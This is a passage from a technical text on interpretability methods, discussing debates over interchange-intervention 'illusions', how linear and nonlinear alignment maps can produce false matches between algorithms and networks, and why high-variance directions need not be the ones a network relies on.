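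Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They first argue that a good direction would also fail the test. In the copying network, the third unit's direction $(0,0,1)$ splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a part that does, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. They calculate that swapping along the second part alone keeps only 20 per cent of the effect.

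That calculation uses a vector of length 0.45, but the swap formula requires length one. Once the vector is rescaled, the swap keeps the full effect, so the counterexample fails. But the same calculation also gives the full effect for the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, because the network has a single output and only one direction can affect that output. The copying network is too small for this test to distinguish good directions from bad ones.

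Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. They regard flipping 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything, because the model gets over 90 per cent of these sentences right and swaps in other studies reached about 85 per cent. They also point out that the other measure can be large even when the swap has little effect. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the swap has removed about half of the preference without changing the answer.

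Makelov and colleagues argued that a partial shift still matters, because several parts of a network often contribute to one answer. In their data the correct name was typically about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and removing 46.7 per cent of the preference would lower that to about 6.5 times. This is a real change, but far short of the effect of the residual-stream direction, which both groups found to work. Wu and colleagues reported that 70 per cent of swaps using that direction succeeded. Requiring a high score on unseen examples would have ruled out the hidden-unit direction in this case.

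### High scores from unrelated directions

A high score isn't always enough to show that the network uses a direction, though. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made a subject's gender appear to control whether a verb is singular or plural, although it doesn't in English. They needed only a direction that separates the genders and another that changes the verb.

Suppose a state has two numbers. The first, $g$, is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" and has no effect on the verb. The second, $n$, is 1 for both nouns, and the verb is singular when $n$ is positive and plural when it is negative. In the coordinates $(g,\,n+g)$, "man" is $(-1,0)$ and "woman" is $(1,2)$. Copying the first coordinate from "woman" into "man" gives $(1,0)$, which converts back to $g=1$ and $n=-1$, so the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap gives $n=3$, so the verb stays singular. Both swaps match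 the rule "feminine subjects take plural verbs", but the network has no such rule.

The change of coordinates causes this, because changing $g$ while keeping $n+g$ fixed also changes $n$. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever the two directions are distinct and the states are separated clearly enough. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

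They also found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B. A published benchmark included the hypothesis that models add two-digit numbers using a variable for the carried 1. If so, a swap that sets this variable to zero should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and swaps in a learned two-dimensional subspace gave strong control over answers in this way. Yet removing the subspace lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at about 99.1. The model may have compensated for the loss, as models sometimes do, but the result gives little reason to think it needs that subspace to add.

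Another check is to plot the undisturbed states. For real subject-verb agreement, the states for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions where the model produces singular and plural verbs. For the false gender rule, the states differed along one direction, but the verb changed along a perpendicular one.

### Can any algorithm be matched to any network?

All these swaps use linear maps between states and variables. The onion codes in small recurrent networks suggest that this restriction is sometimes too strict. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if nonlinear maps are allowed without any limit, one can match almost any algorithm to almost any network that solves the same task.

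The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different states and that, at each layer, every possible output has some state that leads to it. A flexible enough map can then act as a lookup table that assigns each state the values the algorithm's variables would have for the input that produced it. After a swap, the map converts the new combination of values into some state from which the network gives the required answer, so the map itself produces the perfect match.

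This also happened in practice, on the task with Mary and John and an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, swaps gave the predicted answer every time in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

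These high scores came from test sentences that shared names with the training sentences. When the test used new names, the nonlinear map failed. Testing on new examples therefore helps only if they differ from the training sentences in ways that a lookup table can't handle. Another control is to run the same search on an untrained network, which serves much the same purpose as a control task for a probe.

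Restricting the map to linear functions rules out most lookup tables, but it doesn't show that the network's own representations are linear. If an analyst allows only linear maps, a successful swap can't show that a nonlinear description would have been worse. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear representations, but admit that they can't formally justify their intuition that the linear results are more trustworthy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some indirect support, reporting no known case of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. However, this could be because most searches used linear maps. The example with gender and verbs also shows that even a linear map can produce a false match.

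### Variance and importance

A network doesn't necessarily rely most on the properties that account for most of the variance in its states. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on both an easy property and a harder one. The easy property accounted for most of the variance, although the networks had to learn both. A probe could read the easy property with at least 98 per cent accuracy even before training, when the network couldn't yet have learned to use it.

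Networks usually learn easy properties first, which explains part of the difference. When the researchers trained a network on the hard property before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy property still dominated. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that a network can compute a nonlinear property in many ways, and these tend to spread the property's variance over more dimensions.

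In the earlier network of two ReLU units that tests whether its inputs match, PCA ranks a direction that doesn't affect the output above the one that determines it. The hidden states are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ for the two matching inputs and $(0,0)$ for both of the others, and the output is the sum of the two units. The first principal component, $(1,-1)$, has two thirds of the variance. It separates the two kinds of match, but the output is the same for both. The output depends entirely on $(1,1)$, which has the remaining third. A simplified network that kept only the first component would give the same output for every input.

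A simplification can also work well until the data change. Suppose a network's output is $x+5y$, and on familiar inputs $x$ typically varies by 3 and $y$ by 0.1. In PCA, $x$ accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variance, and replacing $y$ with its average changes the output by only about 0.5. If $y$ varies by 2 on new inputs, the typical error is 10, which is larger than the output's usual variation. No test on the familiar inputs would reveal this. Dropping the smallest singular values of a weight matrix carries the same risk when new inputs vary much more along the removed directions.
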